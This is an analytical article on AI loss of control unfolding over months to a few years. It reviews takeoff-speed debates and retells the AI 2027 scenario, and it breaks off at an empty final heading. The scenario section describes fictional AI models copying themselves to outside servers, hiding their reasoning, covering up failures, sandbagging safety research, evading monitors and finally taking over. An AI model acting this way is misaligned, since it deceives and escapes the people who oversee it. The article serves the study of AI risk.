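# AI loss of control over months to a few years

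## What it means to lose control over months or a few years

Loss of control, in writing about AI risk, is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. An example would be an AI agent whose copies run parts of the banking system from servers in forty countries and reappear whenever someone deletes them. In most descriptions of how loss of control could happen, either a single system takes only hours or days to become too powerful for anyone to stop, or people hand over the economy and the state piece by piece until, decades later, they can't take them back. In the intermediate case, months to a few years pass between the first serious warning and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

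Some of the field's best-known researchers now consider the subject pressing. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier helped invent training AI on human feedback, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover within the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

### The basic terms

Definitions of loss of control share a core idea but differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, counts only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues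 in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader and covers the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A lab that can't reliably direct a model in a sealed server room may already meet the EU definition, but it wouldn't meet the stricter ones until the model was somewhere the lab couldn't easily reach.

The difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery is important when a loss of control unfolds over months or a few years, because it could start as the first and become the second. Gruetzemacher (2026) bases the emergency response scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* on this distinction. People can still respond while recovery is possible, for example by cutting networks or switching off data centres. Once it is impossible, response plans are useless and only precautions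 taken earlier could have made a difference.

Control also comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below superhuman ability. By this definition, such losses have been possible for a long time. The definition is probably too broad to pick out the catastrophic cases, but it usefully shows that people can lose control of one thing, such as the trading on an exchange, and keep control of another, such as whether the exchange stays open.

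An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a harmless example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment is different from loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers might still control a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough.

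Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, a definition close to the one in *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A program that beats everyone only at chess doesn't qualify. It would also have to beat the best chemists at chemistry, the best generals at strategy, and so on through almost every field. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

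Takeoff is the growth of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the speed of a takeoff is the time this takes. If AI matches a capable human in March and outclasses every human by December, the takeoff took nine months. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast in 2014.)

How long a takeoff lasts depends heavily on the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 3, a year's worth of progress takes four months. METR, an independent evaluator, judged in autumn 2026 that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Only part of that speed-up comes from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate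 that AI's share is a multiplier of about 1.7, at which a year's worth of progress takes roughly seven months. They stress that speeding up progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

Loss of control can also be dated by the point of no return, when people can no longer change the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues for tracking this point in his essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. In one of his examples, a lab has built a superhuman agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon finish their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The AIs may need years to take over, but it is already too late to prevent it. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, so a single point is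 a simplification. It is still the right date to estimate, because a warning has to come before it to be useful.

### Overnight, or over decades

In the overnight story, an AI system reaches human-level ability at AI research, uses it to improve itself, and far surpasses its makers before they realize what is happening. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, because machines seldom stay at the human level for long. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses two further ideas to explain why such speed would be dangerous: high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and almost any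 goal gives a system reason to gather power and avoid being switched off. Chin compares the scenario to Chile in September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew an elected government six months after its coalition had gained votes. He also identifies a weakness in the case for this scenario, which typically leaves out the concrete physical steps by which a superintelligent system would cause the catastrophe.

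In the slow scenario, people lose control without a coup. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, officials rely on it because it is faster, and each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. Eventually people have little left to bargain with, an outcome that Kulveit and colleagues named gradual disempowerment. The danger comes from many systems and institutions acting on one another, and it doesn't require any single AI to have sinister goals. Chin compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010. Trading had been shifting to machines for years, and algorithms reacting to one another helped wipe out almost $1 trillion of value on US stock markets before the markets rebounded, all in under half an hour.

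A loss of control over months or a few years would leave time for a political response, but with a deadline. There would be a period in which somebody has seen something alarming and everybody else is still arguing about it, which the overnight and decades-long scenarios mostly leave out. Politics hardly matters in the overnight scenario because nobody has time to respond. Over decades, there is plenty of time for politics and no clear deadline, so a parliament can pass a bad law, watch it fail and pass a better one.

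Calling a loss of control "gradual" often leaves unclear how much time there would be to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* holds that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than instantaneously, and that early detection allows timely intervention. That may well be right, but a process could be called gradual whether it took fourteen months or forty years, and a government could do things in forty years that it could not do in fourteen months.

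### When the clock starts and stops

People who write about the speed of AI development measure it between different starting and end points. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six end points, including the arrival of a given capability, the end of human involvement in AI research, the point of no return, a takeover everyone can see, and the death of everyone. Starting points also vary. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which takeoff runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, as described in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and colleagues now watch above all for a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI.

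Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates a different interval, the "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The essay gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Someone can consistently expect a takeoff of one year and a diffusion gap of ten. Christiano's warning about the coming year, counted from November 2026, is a forecast of a date and does not by itself establish how long people would have between a clear warning and the point of no return.

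Three intervals matter most for loss of control: the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, from the first serious warning to the point of no return, and from the point of no return to a visible takeover. A hypothetical example shows how much their lengths can differ.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January, year 1 | A company catches its AI agents copying themselves to outside servers, and says so publicly. This is the first serious warning. |
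| September, year 1 | The company's new model roughly matches capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. |
| March, year 2 | Misaligned successors of that model run at several rival companies and inside two countries' military networks. No person or government can now get them all switched off. This is the point of no return, and nobody notices it. |
| June, year 2 | The strongest of these systems reaches superintelligence. |
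| March, year 4 | The systems openly stop taking orders. |

In this scenario, takeoff lasts nine months, from human-level AI in September to superintelligence in June. The point of no return comes 14 months after the warning, and the world then looks more or less normal for another two years before the takeover becomes visible. The process could fairly be described as taking nine months or more than three years, depending on whether one counts only the takeoff or everything from the warning to the visible takeover. Legislators would care about the 14 months in which they could still act. Only six of those months come after AI reaches human level, so anyone who waits for superintelligence before acting is three months too late.

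If the company had caught its agents in July instead of January, people would have had eight months to respond instead of 14, even though the technology was moving just as fast. If the warning had still come in January but takeoff had lasted nine days instead of nine months, people would have had eight months even if the point of no return had moved up to September. So loss of control can take months even when takeoff is very fast, and people can't tell from the speed of takeoff alone how long they have to act.

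The interval between the first serious warning and the point of no return matters most for policy, but it is also the hardest to measure. People will disagree about which incident counts as that warning, and they may recognise the point of no return only years later, if at all. Capabilities are easier to test, which is probably one reason forecasters so often time the takeoff instead.

### Warning, dispute and rivalry

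Loss of control over months or a few years differs from faster and slower versions in that partial warning, contested response and political races occur together. A warning is partial when an incident is serious enough to frighten some people but unclear enough for others to explain away. Such warnings take months to develop, because investigators need time to work out what happened and the next incident needs time to occur. If control were lost within days, there would be no second incident to compare with the first, while over decades there would probably be so much evidence that few people could dismiss it.

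In a contested response, companies, regulators and legislatures propose remedies, fight over them and only partly carry out some of them. A few days is too short to draft a rule, while decades would give them time to settle their disagreements and correct their mistakes. Kokotajlo describes how such a dispute can end badly even with fairly weak AI. The systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome. People who see the danger then wish they had built a movement earlier, when they had fewer opponents.

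Races between companies and states give even those who take the warning seriously a reason to keep going. A rival needs months to steal or copy a leader's work and catch up. If the takeoff lasted only days, the leader would be out of reach, and if it lasted decades, the two sides could negotiate limits and learn to verify them. Christiano expects slowing down in the middle of a rapid takeoff to have major downsides, partly because the labs' security is too weak to stop others from stealing the systems, or the methods for building them, while a cautious developer waits. He also doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, but they too expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished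 model, if a company trained one soon.

Each of these makes the others worse. The strongest argument against a slowdown is that the warning is unclear, and the second strongest is that a rival is close behind.

### Systems that resist and people who let go

Active loss of control occurs when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by deceiving their overseers or disabling a monitor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes a passive form, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Researchers have focused mostly on active cases that no human intended. But humans could also intend loss of control, and the Singapore Consensus notes that someone might deliberately release highly agentic AI, meaning AI that acts on its own over many steps.

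Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control, and shows that the two need different responses. Against an adversary that adapts, responders need a planned series of escalating measures. If many systems are interacting destructively by accident, for example by competing for electricity or money faster than people can step in, automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading may be enough.

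Both active and passive loss of control can happen over months to a few years, even though it is easy to associate the active kind with a single night and the passive kind with decades. In an active case, engineers might catch a model evading its monitors in spring and patch the behaviour, only for the next model to evade them more skilfully. By the following year, a successor could have copies of itself in places nobody monitors. A passive case can move just as quickly if competition is fierce. For example, a defence ministry might give AI agents charge of its networks because attackers already use such agents. Within a year, the ministry could have lost the staff who used to do the work, and taking the job back would leave the networks open to attack for months.

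The two can also reinforce each other. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, active loss of control requires capable systems, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity to do so. People create that opportunity when they hand decisions over to AI systems. If the ministry's agents turn out to be misaligned, they will already have the permissions they would otherwise have had to steal.

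## How a middle speed emerged from the debate over sudden and slow AI growth

The debate over how quickly AI would outgrow people began in late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on their shared blog about whether one AI project could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, perhaps in days or weeks, an event known as "FOOM". Hanson expected growth to spread across a whole economy, as it had with farming and industry. Neither set out to defend a speed in between. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

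### One machine against the whole economy

Yudkowsky's argument rested on feedback. Human brains have improved tools and sciences for thousands of years but have themselves stayed roughly the same. An AI that understood its own design could improve its ability to invent, and each improvement would make the next one easier to find. He illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the wheelbarrow went faster the further it had already gone, the graph would be an exponential curve.

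His post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) expresses the same idea mathematically. Steady effort gives y = mt, where y is capability, t is time and m is a constant. If the gains feed back into further improvement, growth follows dy/dt = my, the equation for compound interest. Computer hardware was already improving exponentially with ordinary human brains doing the research, so he expected an even steeper curve once the improving computers did the research themselves.

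Hanson's reply began with UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also noted that information leaks, and he thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life mainly because latecomers could copy.

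Engelbart is a weak precedent because people still did all the inventing, and Yudkowsky objected that the loop of self-improvement had never been tight enough. Hanson's broader objection is stronger. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, usually producing exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model can easily show explosive growth if it includes only two factors that help each other and leaves out diminishing returns. Hanson estimated that an AI going from unimportant to all-powerful in a week would need about sixty doublings of capability, or one roughly every three hours. Yudkowsky rejected that figure and expected it to take some years to push an AI to a critical point, with the most extreme growth coming only after the AI had nanotechnology.

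### Why a middle speed looked unlikely

Yudkowsky doubted that a takeoff would last months or years. He argued that when improvements feed back into whatever is doing the improving, the process should either peter out or explode. It would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns to pass between these outcomes, through what he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. The difference between a week and a century matters enormously to people, but that range is narrow on the scale of possible machine speeds, and he saw no reason for AI to fall within it.

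A reader of the post objected that m can take any value, so no special value divides fast growth from slow. The algebra supports the objection. Suppose an AI's capability takes a year to double the first time and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the second takes six months, the third three months, and so on. On paper, capability becomes infinite after two years, which anyone would call explosive. Yet people would still live through those two years, and after the first, the AI would be only twice as capable as when it started.

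Another reader explained in the comments why the first doubling might well take about a year. Humans would do the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and even afterwards the AI would rely on the human economy for parts. If so, this reliance on humans would explain why early growth ran at a pace people can follow. This is probably the best early argument for a middle speed.

Hanson and Yudkowsky briefly discussed the middle case once. In a list of his positions, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument didn't need a one-week FOOM and that a two-year one would be enough. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after a year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping something secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. They had raised two practical questions about a takeoff lasting months or years, when people would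 notice it and what they could do in the time left, but the debate then moved on.

### Bostrom gives the middle a name

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the intermediate speed a separate category. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he didn't rule out a slow one.

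Nick Bostrom replaced the choice between growth that fizzles and growth that explodes with a formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. If effort doubles and the difficulty stays the same, progress doubles. Past a point Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If the difficulty rises at the same time, it cancels some or all of the gain. The formula does not make a takeoff of days more likely than one of months. The length depends on the effort and the difficulty, which researchers could in principle measure.

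One weak spot in Bostrom's case for speed is that a project can use its own products every day and still be very far from the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google. If Google's staff spend a couple of minutes a day on searches, making search 10% faster saves them about 0.05% of their working time, so the next improvement comes only about 1.0005 times as fast. Another weak spot is Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI could leap ahead by reading the whole internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why the AI's less capable predecessors wouldn't have read it already. Language models have since borne out the objection, as they were trained on much of the internet long before they could match a professional at anything difficult.

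Bostrom argued in the book that a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, would give people some chance to respond but too little time to develop new political systems or security measures, so they would have to rely on existing ones. He also expected turbulence, with groups scrambling to gain from the change during it. Which speed would be safest is a separate dispute, and Bostrom's answer depends on more than the time available.

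### A "slow" takeoff that lasts a few years

In 2018 Paul Christiano redefined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, quotes his definition.

World output now grows by just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If output starts at 100, grows by 19% a year for four years to reach 200, and then doubles to 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If output instead grows by 3% a year for four years, to about 113, and then doubles to 226, the takeoff is fast. The two cases differ by only four years of very rapid growth. Christiano's definition sets no upper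 limit, so a century of four-year doublings would also count as slow, but the shortest slow takeoff falls well within Bostrom's "months or years".

A comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, shows how abrupt the slow case could be. It assumes that AI can do any work a person can and that AI output triples every year. In the table below, human output stays at 100.

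| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

World output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Tripling AI output every year is therefore roughly the border between slow and fast growth. Even on the slow side, AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. An official who watched only economic growth would see nothing unusual in the first year and might attribute the second year's growth to an unusually good year for new technology.

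Christiano expected a slow takeoff because useful inventions usually have slightly less useful predecessors. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the post that introduced his definition, he wrote that weaker AI systems would have transformed the world before anyone built a powerful general one. He was never certain of this, and in his comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by the same definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

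### The argument of 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, which led to a long conversation between them. According to their record of it, he mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody died within seconds. He agreed that output might then double within a year, if an AI consuming the solar system counted as output, but he was sure that no four-year doubling would come first.

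One of his reasons was that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait was bureaucracy, so designing one in an hour would barely affect economic output. An AI capable of getting round the bureaucracy would already be dangerous. Another reason was that an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has good reason to wait, while one that can hide all of it can strike. The two systems might be hours apart in development but would behave completely differently.

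Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky said that a small change in design can bring a huge jump in power, because chimps share at least 95% of the human brain's design but have had nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the dispute, reports Christiano's answer that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for science or technology, so a small change could turn out to be enormously useful for both. In his view, AI companies do select for usefulness, so they would have made such an obvious improvement earlier. The post compares evolution to a firm with excellent products whose sales soar when it finally opens a sales department, which is possible only because the firm had neglected such an obvious step for years.

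Christiano has the stronger case on whether the evolutionary jump from chimps to humans suggests a similar jump in AI. Companies compete hard to build the abilities that evolution produced by accident, so it would be odd for them to miss an easy way to get a large improvement. Yudkowsky's case is stronger on economic output, because laws, cautious customers and deceptive AI could all keep growth figures normal while AI systems became dangerous.

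Much of the debate was about whether progress would be smooth, which doesn't determine how long it would take. The Astral Codex Ten article describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal the year it rises from 5 to 15, but society changes completely the year it rises from 66 to 200. People would experience this as a shock even though the underlying progress is smooth.

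### Davidson's three years

While at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson tried to calculate how long the takeoff would last. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), the takeoff starts before AI reaches human level, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

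Davidson estimated the length of the takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) is needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows through better algorithms, better chips and bigger budgets. With human investment alone, it would grow about threefold a year and the takeoff would last eight years. Modelling that investment more carefully, including its bottlenecks, raised the estimate to 12 years. When he also accounted for AI automating part of the research, it fell to about five.

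Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median time from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. He expected superintelligence less than a year later, mainly because AI that could do every cognitive task would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold. The whole process would therefore take roughly four years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports that he considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer for such a change, and compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope.

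These figures depend heavily on how hard it is to build AI that can do everything a professional can. In a post on the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at 25%. With training requirements 100,000 times lower, it rose to 40%. The final report's median date for AI at this level was 2043, which already looks late given that Christiano recently put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. If Davidson overestimated the difficulty, his model implies a takeoff shorter than three years. The model also leaves out training data and delays in deployment, and it can't represent every kind of sudden breakthrough, so its exact figures deserve little trust.

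Davidson's distinction between capability and impact may hold up longer than his numerical estimates. He thought aligned AI would take around ten years to go from performing 20% of economic tasks in practice to performing nearly all of them, because workers would resist and officials would be cautious. Misaligned AI could have its largest effect all at once, when it became able to overpower people and tried to. Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became capable of disempowering humanity. In that case, Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen, even though AI research had been speeding up for years.

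### Months or years

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, instead measures speed by how fast physical technology advances. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026), she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress those fields would make in each calendar year, counting in years at the old human pace.

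On the view she calls fast, automated AI research starts a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, and the better software does more research without needing new chips. Within months, AI is far beyond any human. Batteries and spacecraft barely improve during that time, but the new AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own development, but only after it has automated the physical work of making chips, robots and power supplies. This takes years, and people would see the factories changing before AI could do all of science.

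Cotra suspects that many sceptics about AI catastrophe expect no takeoff at all. They may think that human-level AI is close but expect it to raise economic growth by only half a percentage point, or just to keep growth from falling. Some of this disagreement is hidden because people use the term "human-level" differently. Those who expect such AI within a year or two often have a weaker version in mind, so they count takeoff as starting earlier and lasting longer.

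Bostrom's "moderate" category would cover both takeoffs that last months and takeoffs that last years. Some forecasts still fall outside it. Sceptics expect slower growth, and the last few days of Cotra's fast scenario are faster. But much of the dispute among people who expect a takeoff is now about speeds within the moderate range, and the main question is whether better software is enough to drive the growth or whether AI must first build new factories.

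## Forecast stories in which AI escapes control within about two years

Forecasters who expect better software alone to drive a takeoff have often made their case as a dated story. In the best known, *AI 2027*, an American company automates its own research and within a year has lost control of its AI without noticing. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They invented the leading company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real companies.

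The argument behind the plot is that AI that can do all of a company's coding speeds up its research, much of which goes into building better AI researchers. The AI's work soon becomes too fast and too difficult for people to check, so they use older, weaker AI to check it. By then a rival is so close that stopping to investigate looks like conceding to it. None of these steps requires a sudden leap in intelligence or anyone who wants a disaster.

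### From 1.5 times the normal speed to 50 times

OpenBrain's first large gain comes in early 2026, when a model called Agent-1 helps the company's staff improve their algorithms 50% faster than they could alone, a progress multiplier of 1.5. The authors apply the multiplier only to algorithms, which they estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate.

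| Date in the story | OpenBrain's main AI | Progress multiplier | Time needed for a year's worth of algorithmic progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 4 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 3 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 1 week |

If each multiplier holds until the next one replaces it, OpenBrain makes more than nine years' worth of algorithmic progress in the first nine months of 2027. Two-thirds of that progress comes in August and September, so an official fully briefed at the end of July would have seen only a third of it.

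The early part of this schedule no longer looks far-fetched. In the story, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, and the latest version of Agent-1 could raise that to 2 by the start of 2027. Lifland and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.7 for Anthropic in autumn 2026, which falls between the two, though their measure may not match the story's exactly.

In AI 2027, the pace of research grows far more slowly than the AI workforce. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times normal speed. Agent-3 is the story's "superhuman coder", but research goes only four times as fast as normal because coding was just one of the things holding it up. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about fifty times as fast as people, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. Research still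 goes only 50 times as fast as normal, because OpenBrain is short of computing power for experiments. AI progress as a whole speeds up even less. In June, when algorithms are improving ten times as fast as normal, AI 2027 puts the total speed-up at about five times.

A very high multiplier can't last long either. Suppose people working alone would halve the cost of training a certain model every year and run out of improvements after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would halve the cost every 3.65 days and run out after 18 to 37 days. So the story requires both speed and a lot of room for improvement when AI reaches the human level.

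### What the company knows and whom it tells

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself on other people's servers if it escaped, though the tests don't show whether it would try. OpenBrain decides not to release the model. Only a small group of staff, a few dozen US officials and the Chinese spies inside the company know its full abilities. In February, China steals Agent-2. The White House tightens OpenBrain's security and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

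Agent-3, which follows in March, no longer has to write out its reasoning in words. It passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which *AI 2027* calls "neuralese", so researchers can no longer read its thoughts. When it came out, *AI 2027* reported no known case of a leading company building this into its best models. It acknowledges that if the first AI to automate research still thinks in mostly honest English, people will spot misalignment much more easily and the whole story becomes more optimistic. Much of the plot therefore depends on a technical choice that companies could decide against.

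Agent-3 flatters its users, covers up failures and sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull experiments look exciting. Training makes this rarer, but the safety team can't reliably tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. Most people who know about the model assume it has become more honest.

By June, most of OpenBrain's researchers can't usefully contribute. In July the company announces that it has built human-level AI and releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini. Its American competitors demand regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the president's support. In August the White House asks the Pentagon to plan for attacks on Chinese data centres, while a much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. China has good reason to want an arms control treaty because it has far fewer chips, but its approaches to American diplomats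 fail.

### A leaked memo and a six-to-four vote

Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher of September 2027, is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. The company can easily check whether a program works, but not whether an AI is being honest about a difficult question, so training rewards answers that look honest. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profit and obeys regulations only as far as he must. By this time, Agent-4 also runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity.

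The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Researchers add random noise to copies of the model, which should make them worse at their work, but the copies do better at some safety research. Perhaps the original model was using some of its ability to do that research badly. Probes, which detect particular patterns inside a model, also pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. But probes raise false alarms, and AI research is full of unexplained quirks.

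The safety team has also built misaligned models on purpose and found that its methods can't reliably detect or correct them. A clean test result would therefore have been little evidence that Agent-4 is aligned, though the unreliability of the methods doesn't prove that it is misaligned.

The team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a weaker but more transparent successor. Company leaders are interested, but DeepCent is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The committee votes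 six to four to keep using Agent-4.

The committee probably had more time than it thought. If DeepCent had followed OpenBrain's path two months behind, OpenBrain could have stopped completely for two months before DeepCent caught up. But in August DeepCent's multiplier was 10 to OpenBrain's 25, and new export controls made the gap more likely to grow, so a two-month pause might not have lost OpenBrain the lead. Two months might also have been too short to determine what was wrong with Agent-4, and the committee could not have known either in advance.

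### Control lost in 2027, takeover in 2030

After the vote, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, with the sole goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain uses three older models to monitor Agent-5, but two are obsolete and the third is Agent-4. By December, Agent-5 is a superintelligence. Officials with access talk to it for hours a day, and the committee keeps giving it more freedom because nothing has gone wrong since October. A frightened Chinese government offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses on the grounds that the United States is winning.

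AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. It passes during a cheerful holiday season with a booming economy. Agent-5 could perhaps seize power openly, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it waits and lets them hand over more control. People lose control politically before they lose it physically, because the off switch still works but everyone with the authority to use it trusts the AI.

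In 2028 the United States and China both let their AI systems direct new factories, robots and weapons. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace these rival systems with a single AI that will supposedly serve them both, but the two systems are misaligned and have designed it to serve their own goals. In mid-2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Only then could an ordinary person see that AI had taken over, two and a half years after the last chance to stop it.

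The time for a useful response is much shorter. Less than three months pass between the leak in October 2027 and the point of no return. The safety team makes its discovery in January, almost a year before that point, but for most of that year nearly everyone who could demand a response knows nothing about it.

One of the better arguments for taking the plot of AI 2027 seriously is that it requires little political skill from the AI. AI 2027 argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials in the story already want to beat China and believe that the model is safe, so Agent-5 only has to give them good reasons for what they are inclined to do. Readers who doubt that an AI could talk a president into surrender may still find it easy to believe that it could secure a larger defence budget.

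In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down. It goes back to a weaker model, brings in outside researchers and returns to AI that reasons in readable text, which lets the researchers catch misalignment as it appears. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and government officials, so control stays with humans but only with a few of them. The authors don't recommend the course taken in either ending, though they prefer slowing down to racing.

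### Christiano's scenario for 2027

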